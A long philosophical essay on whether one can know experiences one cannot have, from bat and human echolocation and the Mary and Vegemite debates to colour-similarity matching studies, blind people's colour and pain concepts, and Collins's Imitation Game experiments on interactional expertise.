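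Gordon and Rosenblum played crowd noise through openings of different sizes and asked blindfolded people whether they could walk through without turning or ducking. They varied the volume so that loudness alone would be a poor guide. People still judged the largest opening passable 69% of the time at the lowest volume, and the smallest only 47% of the time at the highest volume.

So Nagel was wrong to say that sonar works like no human sense. It is harder to say whether human echolocation *feels* like anything familiar. One of Supa's blind participants was sure that he felt obstacles on his forehead and that sounds only distracted him. It took a long series of experiments and several collisions to change his mind. Reports like his were once so common that people called the ability "facial vision".

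Knowing how the ability works doesn't end the disagreement about what it feels like. In 1986, H. Ono and colleagues found that many blind and sighted people still reported feeling pressure on the face when they knew they were using sound. The eight blind people whom Kells interviewed for a 2001 study instead described a distinct kind of sense that something was present or that a space was open or closed.

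Schwitzgebel and Gordon think that people usually experience echolocation as hearing, and that they often misjudge this experience. But Schwitzgebel admits some doubt at the end. In Rosenblum's laboratory, he identified the shape in front of him in nine trials out of ten. Back in his office, he leaned towards his computer monitor saying "da da da da", and wasn't sure whether its square shape sounded like anything.

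People who have used echolocation disagree about what it is like, so having an experience doesn't guarantee a clear idea of it. If a human expert can't say whether her own echolocation is more like hearing or touch, she may not be able to tell us much about a bat's.

Still, human echolocation probably narrows the gap. Allen-Hermanson thinks that bat sonar is a form of hearing, and that expert human echolocators may therefore give us some access to it. McGinn, in *Bat Science*, also allows that our hearing and sight may give us a partial understanding. But bats call much faster than people can click, mostly at pitches too high for us to hear, and some choose their prey by how fast its wings beat. A person who can barely tell a square from a circle is a beginner by comparison. She can perhaps imagine echolocating much better, but it is hard to see how she could check whether she had imagined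 it correctly.

### Mary and the taste of Vegemite

Nagel concludes that there are facts about bats' experience that we can't conceive. Some philosophers agree that we are missing something but deny that it is a fact. They usually argue about a human example that Frank Jackson introduced in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982).

*What Mary Didn't Know* (Jackson, 1986) describes a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, Mary has learned every physical fact, including everything about how people's brains respond to colour. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thinks she learns what it is like to see red, and also realises that other people's experiences had a feature she had known nothing about, even though she knew every physical fact about those people. He concludes that some facts are not physical.

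Jackson insists that his argument, unlike Nagel's, doesn't depend on what anyone can imagine. Perhaps Mary could have imagined red by a lucky effort, but she still wouldn't have *known* what seeing it was like. She has normal eyes and can find out by leaving the room, whereas a zoologist who knew everything about bats' brains would have no similar way to experience sonar.

In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, David Lewis (1983) replies to this kind of argument with the example of Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread. He agrees that no amount of science can teach people what Vegemite tastes like if they have never tasted it. But he thinks that tasting it gives them abilities, such as recognising and imagining the taste, rather than information. Lewis credits this view, the *ability hypothesis*, to Laurence Nemirow, who had made the same reply in a review of Nagel's work.

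Lewis illustrates the idea with an imaginary machine. It stores whatever people tell it and can reason from that. When people show it a pattern, it makes a template that lets it recognise the pattern later, but it can't make a template from a description. If someone describes a pattern to it completely and then shows it the pattern, the machine gains the ability to recognise the pattern but no new information. Lewis suggests that people may be rather like this.

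Jackson answered that Mary gains more than abilities. Suppose that after seeing the tomato she remembers a lecture on scepticism about other minds, and starts to worry about whether other people's experiences are like hers. Her abilities stay the same throughout, so she can't be worrying about those. Jackson thinks she is asking whether she has learned a fact about other people. A defender of Lewis could say that she already knew this fact, since she knew that other people's brains respond to tomatoes as hers does. But this assumes that facts about brains settle what experiences are like, which Jackson denies.

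Cath discusses another objection, from Earl Conee. Suppose Mary has no visual imagination. While she is looking at the tomato, she seems to know what it is like to see red, even though she can't imagine it. Nemirow replied that without imagination, Mary may lack the knowledge too. Cath points out that each could be right about a different time. During an experience, knowing what it is like may require only noticing it, and afterwards the knowledge may consist in abilities.

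Lewis may also have conceded more than his critics think. According to *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, he didn't claim in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that Mary learns only abilities. He probably used "information" to mean only what rules out possible ways for the world to be.

Jackson later gave up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that someone who knew enough about the physical world could in principle deduce what the redness of red things is, even though this seems impossible.

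The dispute between Lewis and the early Jackson does not matter much for the bat case, because both deny that science lessons alone can teach people what an unfamiliar experience is like. On either view, a zoologist could know everything about bats' brains and still not know what sonar is like for a bat. Jackson's later view is more hopeful, since it allows that what an experience is like could be deduced from physical facts, but nobody has yet carried out such a deduction, even for seeing red.

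Lewis's view suggests that the limit is less firm than Nagel feared, because people might acquire the missing abilities in unusual ways. Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, quotes Lewis as saying that having an experience is "the best way or perhaps the only way" to learn what it is like. But in his Vegemite example, Lewis allows that artificial means might produce the same experience, or counterfeit the traces it leaves, in someone who had never eaten any. If surgeons could give a person the traces that sonar leaves in a bat, she might know what sonar is like without becoming a bat. Nagel would probably ask whether a human brain could have such traces and still be human.

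Lewis says that tasting Vegemite gives a person several abilities, including the ability to predict her own behaviour by imagining it. Someone who knows the taste can easily say whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. A zoologist can't predict in this way whether a bat will chase a second moth, but she can count how many it caught last night.

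## What can be known of an experience one cannot have

In 1974, Nagel proposed an objective phenomenology that would describe experiences, even a bat's sonar, to people who can't have them. He suggested starting with humans, by looking for concepts that would explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. He thought comparisons between the senses, such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet", were of little use. He had more hope for describing "structural features of perception", though he expected any such description to leave something out.

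Nagel did not take the idea much further. The philosopher Andrew Lee has since worked it out in detail and argues that we can understand some facts about even the most exotic experiences of bats, octopuses or aliens.

### Facts open to every point of view

Lee defines a point of view as a set of capacities for having experiences. Most people's point of view includes the capacity to see red and to smell cinnamon, but not to sense a magnetic field. Lee calls a fact *objective* if a creature could understand it from any possible point of view, and *subjective* if a creature could understand it only from particular ones.

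Lee holds that understanding a fact means grasping what it would be for it to be true, which doesn't require being able to find out whether it is. Perhaps nobody could ever discover whether the number of electrons in the universe is prime, but anyone who knows what electrons and primes are understands the question. For Lee, the fact that water is H₂O also counts as objective even though a dog lacks the intelligence to understand it, because the dog's failure doesn't come from having the wrong kind of experiences.

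By this definition, beings with no experiences have no point of view, though Lee admits that this is partly a stipulation. So if a computer has no experiences, Lee's argument gives us no reason to think it could understand any fact about what ours are like, however many such facts it can print out.

To think about what an experience is like, one needs a concept of it, and Lee describes four ways of getting one. A man with toothache can get a concept of it by *introspection*, attending to how it feels. He can form a general concept of pain by *abstraction* from toothaches, burns and stubbed toes. *Extrapolation* extends a familiar range of experience. In David Hume's example, someone who has seen every shade of blue except one can form an idea of the missing shade. *Recombination* combines familiar experiences, so that someone who has seen red and heard a trumpet can conceive of doing both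 at once.

All four methods start from experiences that a person can have. Even someone who used them perfectly could not work out what an experience is like if it differed in kind from all of her own, and Lee thinks this is why many facts about experience are subjective. The argument doesn't show that a bat's experience of sonar differs from ours in this way. If sonar is a form of hearing, extrapolation might give us a partial understanding of what it is like.

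### Why structure is different

A *structural fact about experience* is a fact about how experiences are related or organised, not about their specific quality. Human colour experiences, for example, vary in hue, brightness and saturation (how vivid a colour is). If we remove from this description everything that only a sighted person could grasp, we can still say that these experiences vary in three independent ways and that some are more alike than others.

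Lee argues that understanding a purely structural fact takes only the general concept of an experience and a stock of structural concepts, such as number, part and distance. Any creature that has experiences of some kind has the material for the general concept. We need the same structural concepts for mathematics and physics, which are the standard examples of subjects that don't depend on a point of view. We can also have a concept of a structure without experiencing it, since mathematicians can reason about spaces with a trillion dimensions.

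The first step might fail for a creature whose only experience was one unchanging hum, because it would have nothing to abstract from. Humans don't have that problem, because our experience varies. If a scientist told us that an alien's sensations varied in seven independent ways, we would understand her and learn that those sensations vary in more ways than our colours do.

A structural description of an experience improves on the schematic conception that Nagel thought we could form. It can be so specific that it fits very few experiences, and a creature that has none of them could still understand it.

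One might object that such facts are about numbers and distances, not about what anything is like. Lee replies that physics also describes mostly how things are related, and nobody concludes that we learn nothing about the physical world from physics. That seems a fair answer to the objection that structural facts aren't about experience at all. It won't satisfy someone who wants to know what the alien's sensations are like in the way she knows what red is like, and Lee doesn't claim it will.

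He also points out that even if we knew every physical fact about an animal, and knew that it was conscious, we couldn't strictly deduce whether its experiences varied in one way or in ten. We would have to infer this from its behaviour and from assumptions about how brains and experiences are connected. People are easier to investigate because we can ask them what looks similar to what.

### Matching two people's colours

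Suppose Ines looks at four coloured cards and rates how different each pair looks, from 0 (no difference) to 7 (a very large difference).

| Ines | red | orange | yellow | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| orange | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| yellow | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| blue | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Ravi rates the same cards, but a friend replaces the colour names in his table with numbers, in an order that Ines doesn't know.

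| Ravi | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Ines can match the tables without the names. In her table, the smallest difference is between red and orange, and the largest is between red and blue. In Ravi's, the smallest is between 2 and 3, and the largest is between 1 and 3. Red and 3 each appear in both pairs, so they correspond. The only matching that makes all the numbers agree is therefore 3 with red, 2 with orange, 1 with blue, and 4 with yellow.

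Ines waits until now to ask her friend which card was which. If card 3 is the red one, the red card has the same place among Ravi's experiences as among hers. If it is the blue one, they have discovered a difference that their shared use of the word "red" had hidden. So she shouldn't start by assuming that her red card matches Ravi's.

The method works because Ines's table is lopsided. Suppose the cards were red, yellow, green and blue, spaced evenly around a circle, so that neighbours differed by 4 and opposites by 6. Eight matchings would then fit perfectly. One of them swaps red and green but leaves yellow and blue unchanged, so Ravi might see tomatoes as Ines sees grass, and their tables would still be identical. If every card differed from every other by the same amount, all 24 possible matchings would fit.

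Real colours are less symmetrical than this. For instance, the strongest yellows are light and the strongest blues are dark, so someone who had the two swapped would probably give different ratings. Researchers can therefore test how far the structure of colour settles which experience goes with which.

### Ninety-three colours

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) did this kind of matching with 93 colours. They collected ratings online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, and checked this with a standard kind of test. Most of the colour-blind group probably had difficulty with reds and greens. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, too few for a full table, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and compared the pooled tables.

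Four cards can be matched by hand, but the number of ways to match 93 colours has 145 digits. The researchers used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. A program starts with a guess about which colours in one table correspond to which in the other, and a colour may correspond partly to several. The program then adjusts the guess so that colours far apart in one table correspond to colours far apart in the other. Because it can settle on a poor solution, the researchers ran it 200 times for each comparison and kept the result with the least disagreement. They used the colours' real identities only afterwards, to check how often the matches were correct.

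The figures below are averages over 20 random selections of participants. They show how often the correct colour was the program's first choice, or among its first three or five.

| Groups compared | First choice | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
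| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Within each kind of vision, the relations between colours were almost enough to identify them. The program's first choice was not always right, but the correct colour was nearly always among its first five. When it matched colours between the two kinds of vision, it did little better than guessing.

A simple correlation would have missed this mismatch. In one pair of typical and colour-blind groups, the two tables of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, which looks like fair agreement. But calculating it means assuming that red and green for one group correspond to red and green for the other, which is the point in question. Kawakita and colleagues think the matching failed because colour-blind participants rated reds and greens as similar, while everyone else rated them as very different.

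The study compared groups, and two groups can have very similar averages even if their members differ a good deal. The researchers estimate that comparing individuals would require each person to make more than 4,000 judgements.

### What the ratings measure

A difference between two groups' similarity ratings may also come from careless answers. The psychologist Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues compared children's and adults' ratings of how similar colours are, and Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) presents the work as a new way of studying young children's conscious experience. The children's ratings were broadly like the adults', with small changes by age. *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (Bosten and Franklin, 2025) reproduced those changes by adding random errors to adults' answers, with more errors for younger ages. So the children may have seen the same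 similarities as adults but reported them less reliably.

Random error probably doesn't explain the result for colour blindness, since the colour-blind groups matched each other at least as well as the typical groups did. Bosten and Franklin's second objection, which applies to both studies, is that models of signals early in the visual system can account well for ratings of this kind, so the ratings can't isolate conscious experience. This is a good reason not to treat the ratings as a direct picture of experience. It is a weaker reason to doubt that colour-blind and typical people experience colour differently, because it would be odd if red and green looked very different to someone who can barely tell them apart.

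People can also rate similarities from what others have told them. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier studies in which colour-blind people arranged colours by similarity. They arranged colour patches along two dimensions, from blue to yellow and from dark to light. With colour words, they added a third dimension, from red to green, as people with typical vision do. They had apparently learned from other people that red and green are very different, although the patches didn't look that way to them.

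Jonauskaite and colleagues found something similar for emotions. They asked 64 colour-blind men and 66 men who were not to link 12 colours with emotions such as joy and sadness. The two groups gave very similar answers, with a correlation of 0.82 when the colours were presented as words and 0.80 when they were presented as patches.

Jonauskaite and colleagues think it likely that red-green colour-blind people see mostly blues and yellows. If so, Lee's four methods work better for people with typical vision, who can form some idea of what colour-blind people see by leaving out reds and greens. A man who has never seen the difference between red and green would have to add a dimension to imagine typical vision, and extrapolation works only along dimensions one already has.

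### Colour without sight

The trumpet comparison that Nagel dismissed comes from John Locke, who wrote of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Blind people today know much more about colour. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) reports that many know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that people arrange colours in a circle. Someone who knows this could fill in much of Ines's table.

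Blind people can also reason about colour. In a study described by the National Eye Institute (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared sighted adults with adults blind from birth. Both groups understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Bedny contrasts this with the idea, dating back to Locke, that a blind person could learn the colour of marigolds only as an arbitrary fact.

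Blind people's knowledge is less detailed. In another study by Kim and colleagues, blind and sighted participants both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. Part of the reason may be that sighted people don't put such details into words. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same matching method as the colour study to compare how people judged materials by eye with how they described them. The visual judgements and the descriptions matched for broad categories but not for individual items. If sighted people's descriptions leave out such details, someone who depends on those descriptions will miss them too.

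Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people about 100 things, such as a peacock, a cello and a lemon. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how far people experience each thing through sight, touch and other senses. The blind participants gave an average rating of 4.09 for sight and the sighted participants 4.36, which is not a reliable difference in groups of this size. The blind participants gave clearly higher ratings for touch, averaging 3.35 against 2.74.

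The researchers deliberately asked how *people* experience these things, because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 for sight every time. So the ratings show that blind people know how much vision matters to others. That knowledge is useful for following sighted people, but it is different from thinking of a lemon as yellow.

In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of what blind people think of unprompted. They gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers words and asked them to list features of the things named. The blind participants mentioned visual features such as colour about a third less often for animals and for large objects like bridges, but mentioned the sounds of animals more often. When describing colour, they wrote at most that something was colourful,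 whereas sighted participants wrote of a yellow lion or a red cockscomb.

The participants also had six seconds to act out each word without speaking. For "spoon", sighted people typically pretended to eat, while blind people often shaped the hollow of the spoon with their hands. Blind people acted out fewer of the animals than sighted people did, and some said afterwards that they didn't know how certain animals move.

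Speed and colleagues describe an older study by Connolly and colleagues that shows the same gap between having knowledge and using it. Most of its blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Similarly, a blind man may understand why his wife is upset that the new curtains clash with the sofa, yet never have wondered whether they would clash.

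Brain scans also suggest that blind and sighted people store similar knowledge differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which both groups heard the names of colours and judged how similar the colours were. Activity in a visual area reflected the similarities in sighted people, while activity in areas involved in language reflected them in blind people. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that both sighted people and people blind from an early age think of red as heavier than yellow, though the association is weaker in blind people.

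### Judging pain without having felt it

Some people are born unable to feel pain, and may not notice that they have burned themselves. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues, compared how such patients and other people judge the pain of others. The patients rated descriptions of painful situations much as everyone else did, and were about as ready to see pain in people's faces. But when they watched videos of people getting hurt without any visible or audible reaction, the patients rated the pain lower than the other participants did, and their ratings varied more from one patient to another. Patients who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire gave higher ratings, but the other participants' ratings were not linked to their empathy scores.

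This pattern makes sense if there are several ways to judge pain. Anyone can learn from conversation that kidney stones are agony, and anyone can see a grimace. But someone who sees a finger caught in a door, without seeing the person's face or hearing a cry, has to judge the pain from the injury. Simulation theory suggests that most people can do this by imagining their own finger there, but the patients have no pain of their own to imagine.

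In 2009 Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of patients and other people while they observed pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, two regions that respond to other people's pain were active in both groups. The Psychologist reports that only the patients' empathy scores correlated with activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. Danziger and colleagues suggested that the patients were using perspective-taking to make up for being unable to simulate the pain. That is plausible, but those regions are also active in many other tasks, so the scans are weaker evidence than the ratings.

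The patients also have more relevant experience to draw on in understanding pain than a blind person has in understanding colour. They know fear, grief and probably nausea, and from these they can form the idea of a feeling so bad that one wants it to stop. This may be most of what a friend with a broken wrist needs them to understand, but they can't learn from it how a burn feels different from a cramp.

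### When the structure is known

Kawakita and colleagues suggest that researchers can pick out an experience more precisely if they record more of its relations. For example, people think of red as warm, so also asking how colours compare with sounds and temperatures might rule out a swap that comparisons among colours alone would allow.

The philosopher Keith Allen points out in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that if you see red differently from me, you may see every other colour differently too, and the relations between them could stay the same. Kawakita and colleagues accept that matching structures are not enough to show that two people have the same experiences. They treat a match as a necessary condition, so a mismatch would rule out sameness.

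A match with human ratings does not show that the other system has any experience. The colour ratings of recent language models line up with those of people, but Kawakita and colleagues do not conclude that the models see colours.

Another reason to expect two people to have the same experiences is that their eyes and brains are so alike. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded brain activity in 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows. The responses were similar enough across people that the researchers could tell from a person's brain activity which colour that person was seeing. Bartels said this could not settle how it feels to see red. Still, it would be surprising if two brains that responded so similarly produced quite different experiences of colour. We can rely on this likeness far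 less with bats, so even a complete structural description of their sonar would leave much more uncertain about their experience.

Lee thinks our knowledge of another creature's experience would be purely structural only if that creature were inconceivably unlike us. Because bats and humans both hear, a zoologist could describe the structure of a bat's echoes and add that some of them may be a little like very fast, very high clicks.

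Someone who went from knowing the structure of an experience to having it would show how the two differ. Suppose a woman blind from birth learns Ines's table by heart, and surgeons then give her sight. Real patients need time to make sense of what they see, but suppose she can judge at once how different the four cards look. She could find the red one without anyone naming it, because it is the card that belongs to both the most similar pair and the most different pair. But before the operation, she could not have learned from the table how the cards would look to her.

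## Whether a way of life can be learned through language alone

A woman blind from birth can memorise a table of colour similarities, but she learns much more about colour from ordinary conversation. She hears that a shirt has faded, that the neighbours' new door is hideous, and that someone went white when the phone rang. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, thinks talk can teach a person a whole form of life, including practices she could never take up herself.

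Collins started from Winch's view that people's concepts and activities depend on each other. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) argues that this is true of communities but need not be true of each person in them. A community's language depends on what its members do, and therefore on their bodies. Nobody would talk about backhands and second serves if no group had ever been able to play tennis. But *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) holds that one person can learn what it is to play tennis, in principle with all its practical nuances, just by talking to players.

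Collins therefore accepts the *social embodiment thesis*, that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but rejects the *individual embodiment thesis*, that each speaker needs a body of that kind.

### The company a lion keeps

Collins applies this to Wittgenstein's lion. Lions' knees don't bend as ours do, so a community of talking lions would have no word that worked like "chair". Collins agrees that we wouldn't understand one of these lions, but he thinks this is because "the large majority of its friends and acquaintances had lion-like bodies", not because it has one itself. If a cub that could talk grew up in a human household, it would learn to talk about chairs as we do.

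As a reading of Wittgenstein, Collins's argument has the same fault as the usual one, because it is about understanding the lion's words, whereas Wittgenstein wrote about understanding the lion. It is still a better argument. The usual one assumes that nobody can understand words from a form of life they don't share, and Collins replies that an outsider can come to share it by talking. By the same reasoning, a person who spent years in conversation with lions could come to understand them. Burns reached a similar conclusion, though he thought the person would spend those years building shared practices.

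Much depends on the cub being capable of conversation. The dog at the door has spent its life in human company and still can't follow talk about Wednesday. So a learner needs both the right company and whatever allows children to learn to speak. Collins and Evans accept a limit of this kind even for people, noting that their view needs modifying because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

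### Talking about it and doing it

*Interactional expertise* is Collins's term for fluency in the language of a practice, gained by talking with its practitioners without taking part in it. He contrasts it with *contributory expertise*, which includes being able to carry out the practice. Someone might learn to say everything that can be said about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one. According to Collins and Evans, though, talk can teach her enough about a practice to make technical judgements as sound as a practitioner's. They mention sports coaches who were never athletes and managers who run scientific projects without doing the science.

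Their boldest claim, the *strong interactional hypothesis*, is that a person with only interactional expertise could in principle become so fluent that no test using language alone would distinguish her from a practitioner. The hypothesis is hard to refute because anyone who fails may not have had enough conversation, and hard to confirm because anyone who passes may have learned partly by watching or joining in.

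### How the Imitation Game works

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with the Imitation Game, which they adapted from the party game on which Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence. Three players sit apart and exchange written messages. The judge and one other player belong to the target group, say sighted people, and the third player is an outsider pretending to belong to it.

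The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight, and tries to find some that only a real member could answer well. A sighted judge might ask how far beyond the line a tennis ball has to land before it is obviously out. Both other players reply, and the judge decides which is the pretender, says how confident she is and gives her reasons. The researchers repeat this with other players. If the pretenders have enough interactional expertise, the judges should do no better than guessing. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* describes a later online version, run with purpose-built software, that lets researchers compare whole populations.

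In games published in 2006, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison, pretended to have it. According to Cardiff University's *Publications*, an annotated list of the group's work, judges could not distinguish the colour-blind pretenders from people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch failed to pass as having it.

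Both groups of pretenders lacked a perceptual ability, so that can't explain why one group failed. Collins and his colleagues explain the difference by what each group had heard. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, but few people know anyone with perfect pitch.

This also explains why colour-blind people should find it easier to pass as colour-perceivers than colour-perceivers would to pass as colour-blind. A colour-blind boy hears every day about green lights, ripe strawberries and socks that don't match, while his classmates rarely hear what it is like to ask a friend whether the meat is still pink. In line with this, Collins and Evans found that blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. They say they had chosen blindness to find where their hypothesis failed, and were surprised that it did not fail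 there.

The judges may also account for part of this pattern. A blind judge has probably spent years correcting sighted people's mistakes about blindness and knows what to ask. Most sighted judges have never had to think about what seeing involves, so their questions may be easier. The analysis was also flawed because Collins and Evans treated the results as independent even though some people played more than one role, as *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) points out.

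### Describing how to cross a street

Arsal and colleagues ran a version in which every pretender had the same task. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and to say what they were thinking. Seven of the blind speakers had been blind from birth and one from the age of three, though most had some remaining vision. Each speaker did the task once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. Judges then read or listened to the 32 descriptions and decided whether each was genuine.

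The researchers used a measure called *d*′, which is 0 for a judge who is guessing and rises as the judge gets better at telling real descriptions from imitations. The percentages in the table show how often a judge with each score would be right if they favoured neither answer.

| Judges | Spotting sighted people posing as blind | Spotting blind people posing as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
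| 136 sighted people with little contact with blind people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |
| 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |

The blind judges could spot sighted pretenders, as Collins and Evans would expect. On crossing the street, one blind speaker explained how to let cars going straight ahead shield you from cars turning left, while a sighted pretender mentioned listening for traffic and finding the button. The specialists averaged 13 years' experience but were not reliably better than other sighted judges.

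The sighted judges could also spot blind people pretending to be sighted, which the researchers had not predicted. Only the blind judges could not do this reliably. The pretenders' idea of how sighted people cross a road apparently sounded right to other blind people but slightly wrong to people who can see.

Judges may also have used length to spot sighted pretenders, since genuine descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words and sighted people's imitations 184. Length was little help in spotting blind pretenders, whose imitations averaged 77 words against 85 for genuine sighted descriptions. But seven of the eight sighted speakers were students, while the blind speakers were on average twenty years older. The sighted judges, also mostly students, may have recognised how other students talk. The specialists, mostly middle-aged, also did better than guessing, so age is probably not the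 whole explanation.

Sighted people pretending to be blind were, if anything, easier to catch than blind people pretending to be sighted. Arsal and colleagues suggest that sighted people can get some idea of blindness by closing their eyes, whereas people blind from birth have no way to try out seeing, but this difference does not seem to have helped the sighted pretenders much.

The task itself may explain more. In the original game, the judge asks a question, so the pretender knows what to talk about. Here the pretenders had to think of what a sighted person would notice without a question to guide them, and blind people mention visual features less often when nobody prompts them. A blind man may know that drivers and pedestrians look at each other and still not think to mention it.

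### A sociologist among physicists

Collins is the best-known pretender. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with gravitational-wave physicists than with anyone else, including his fellow sociologists. These physicists were trying to detect tiny ripples in space-time from events such as colliding stars. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner.

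A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to the sociologist Harry Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists received both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two decided that Collins was the physicist.

If those two had tossed coins, both would have been wrong one time in four, so their mistake proves little. It is more impressive that seven experts couldn't decide, but the rules helped Collins. The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, objects that a mathematical problem would have exposed him at once. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. Collins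 had asked physicists how much mathematics they had used when they last read a paper. He concluded that physics needs mathematics, but a person can understand a good deal of physics without it.

In 2015 Collins took a more demanding test to see whether his expertise had faded. A physicist at Cardiff set eight new questions, such as whether one could disentangle two identical signals that arrived a second apart. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several markers graded all 72 answers in random order, from 1 (the person doesn't know the field) to 4 (the person does). The maximum score was 32, and the table gives the averages.

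| Who answered | Marked by four other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 | 19 |

The physicists gave Collins marks much closer to their colleagues' than to the astronomers'. This casts doubt on the Physics World reviewer's view that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist with interactional expertise. But the questions required explanations, not calculations, and a referee may need to check both.

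Collins also lost marks in a way that supports his theory. One question asked why a detector might be built underground. He thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by moving air, and he marked the physicists down for saying otherwise. His answer had been right ten years earlier. Since then physicists had found that ripples in the ground mattered much more, and he had missed the change because he was attending only about one meeting a year. Collins and Evans think interactional expertise always needs upkeep, because it depends on the talk of people still doing the work.

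### Understanding or fluent talk

Collins's marking of other people's answers is some evidence that he had learned more than how to sound like a physicist, because knowing impressive phrases wouldn't have helped him mark as physicists do. His marks separated the physicists from everyone else much as the physicists' own marks did, whereas the social scientists who were new to the subject gave every group about the same marks.

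A conversation from 2000 is better evidence. Collins was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave project, about whether it was ready to build its four-kilometre detectors. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level required, and that the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up the laser light, which the large detectors would need. Barish said it had not. Collins then asked whether noise could depend on the arrangement, and Barish answered "Of course", although he thought such noise could be overcome with hard work and was not a fundamental obstacle. To think of those questions, Collins had to see what Barish's argument left out. However, Collins was defending the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist, and may have learned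 some of this from him.

Collins and Evans define understanding as the kind people show in conversation, so a good enough player of the Imitation Game understands by definition. This kind of understanding covers a large part of following someone, because much of responding as others do is saying the right thing. It doesn't cover experiential grasp, since a colour-blind man may pass even though red and green look much alike to him.

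Understanding people also takes more than technical fluency, as Collins found when the LIGO detectors picked up the first gravitational wave in September 2015. Over the first two days he saved emails from 45 people, but he knew only about 20 of them. When he told one scientist that he found somebody's argument very weird, the scientist replied that it was perhaps not so weird, considering who had made it. Collins didn't know the person, so he couldn't tell how seriously to take the argument. He was in much the same position as Wittgenstein's visitor to a strange country. A few more years of lunches with the scientists would probably have helped him much more than learning to build detectors.

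### How much of a body a speaker needs

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected Collins's view. He thought people understand the world by moving about and acting in it with their bodies. As Arsal and colleagues describe this position, someone who can't carry out an activity can't understand it. If that were right, Collins should have done badly on the physicists' questions, since he had never done their work.

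The dispute began over whether computers need bodies to be intelligent. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, cited the case of Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, yet she spoke fluently, and Lenat thought she had learned this through conversation. Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a sense of front and back, and could build on that. Collins answered that if this is enough, a person needs very little of a body, and conversation can supply the rest.

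Selinger and a co-author also charged Collins with treating the body as merely the sum of its parts, and Collins responds in *The trouble with madeleine* (2004). The charge has some force, because a person who cannot see and can move very little still gets hungry, feels the cold and dislikes needles. In a later exchange, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger called Collins's evidence valuable but challenged him to show how something with no body at all could become fluent in any language.

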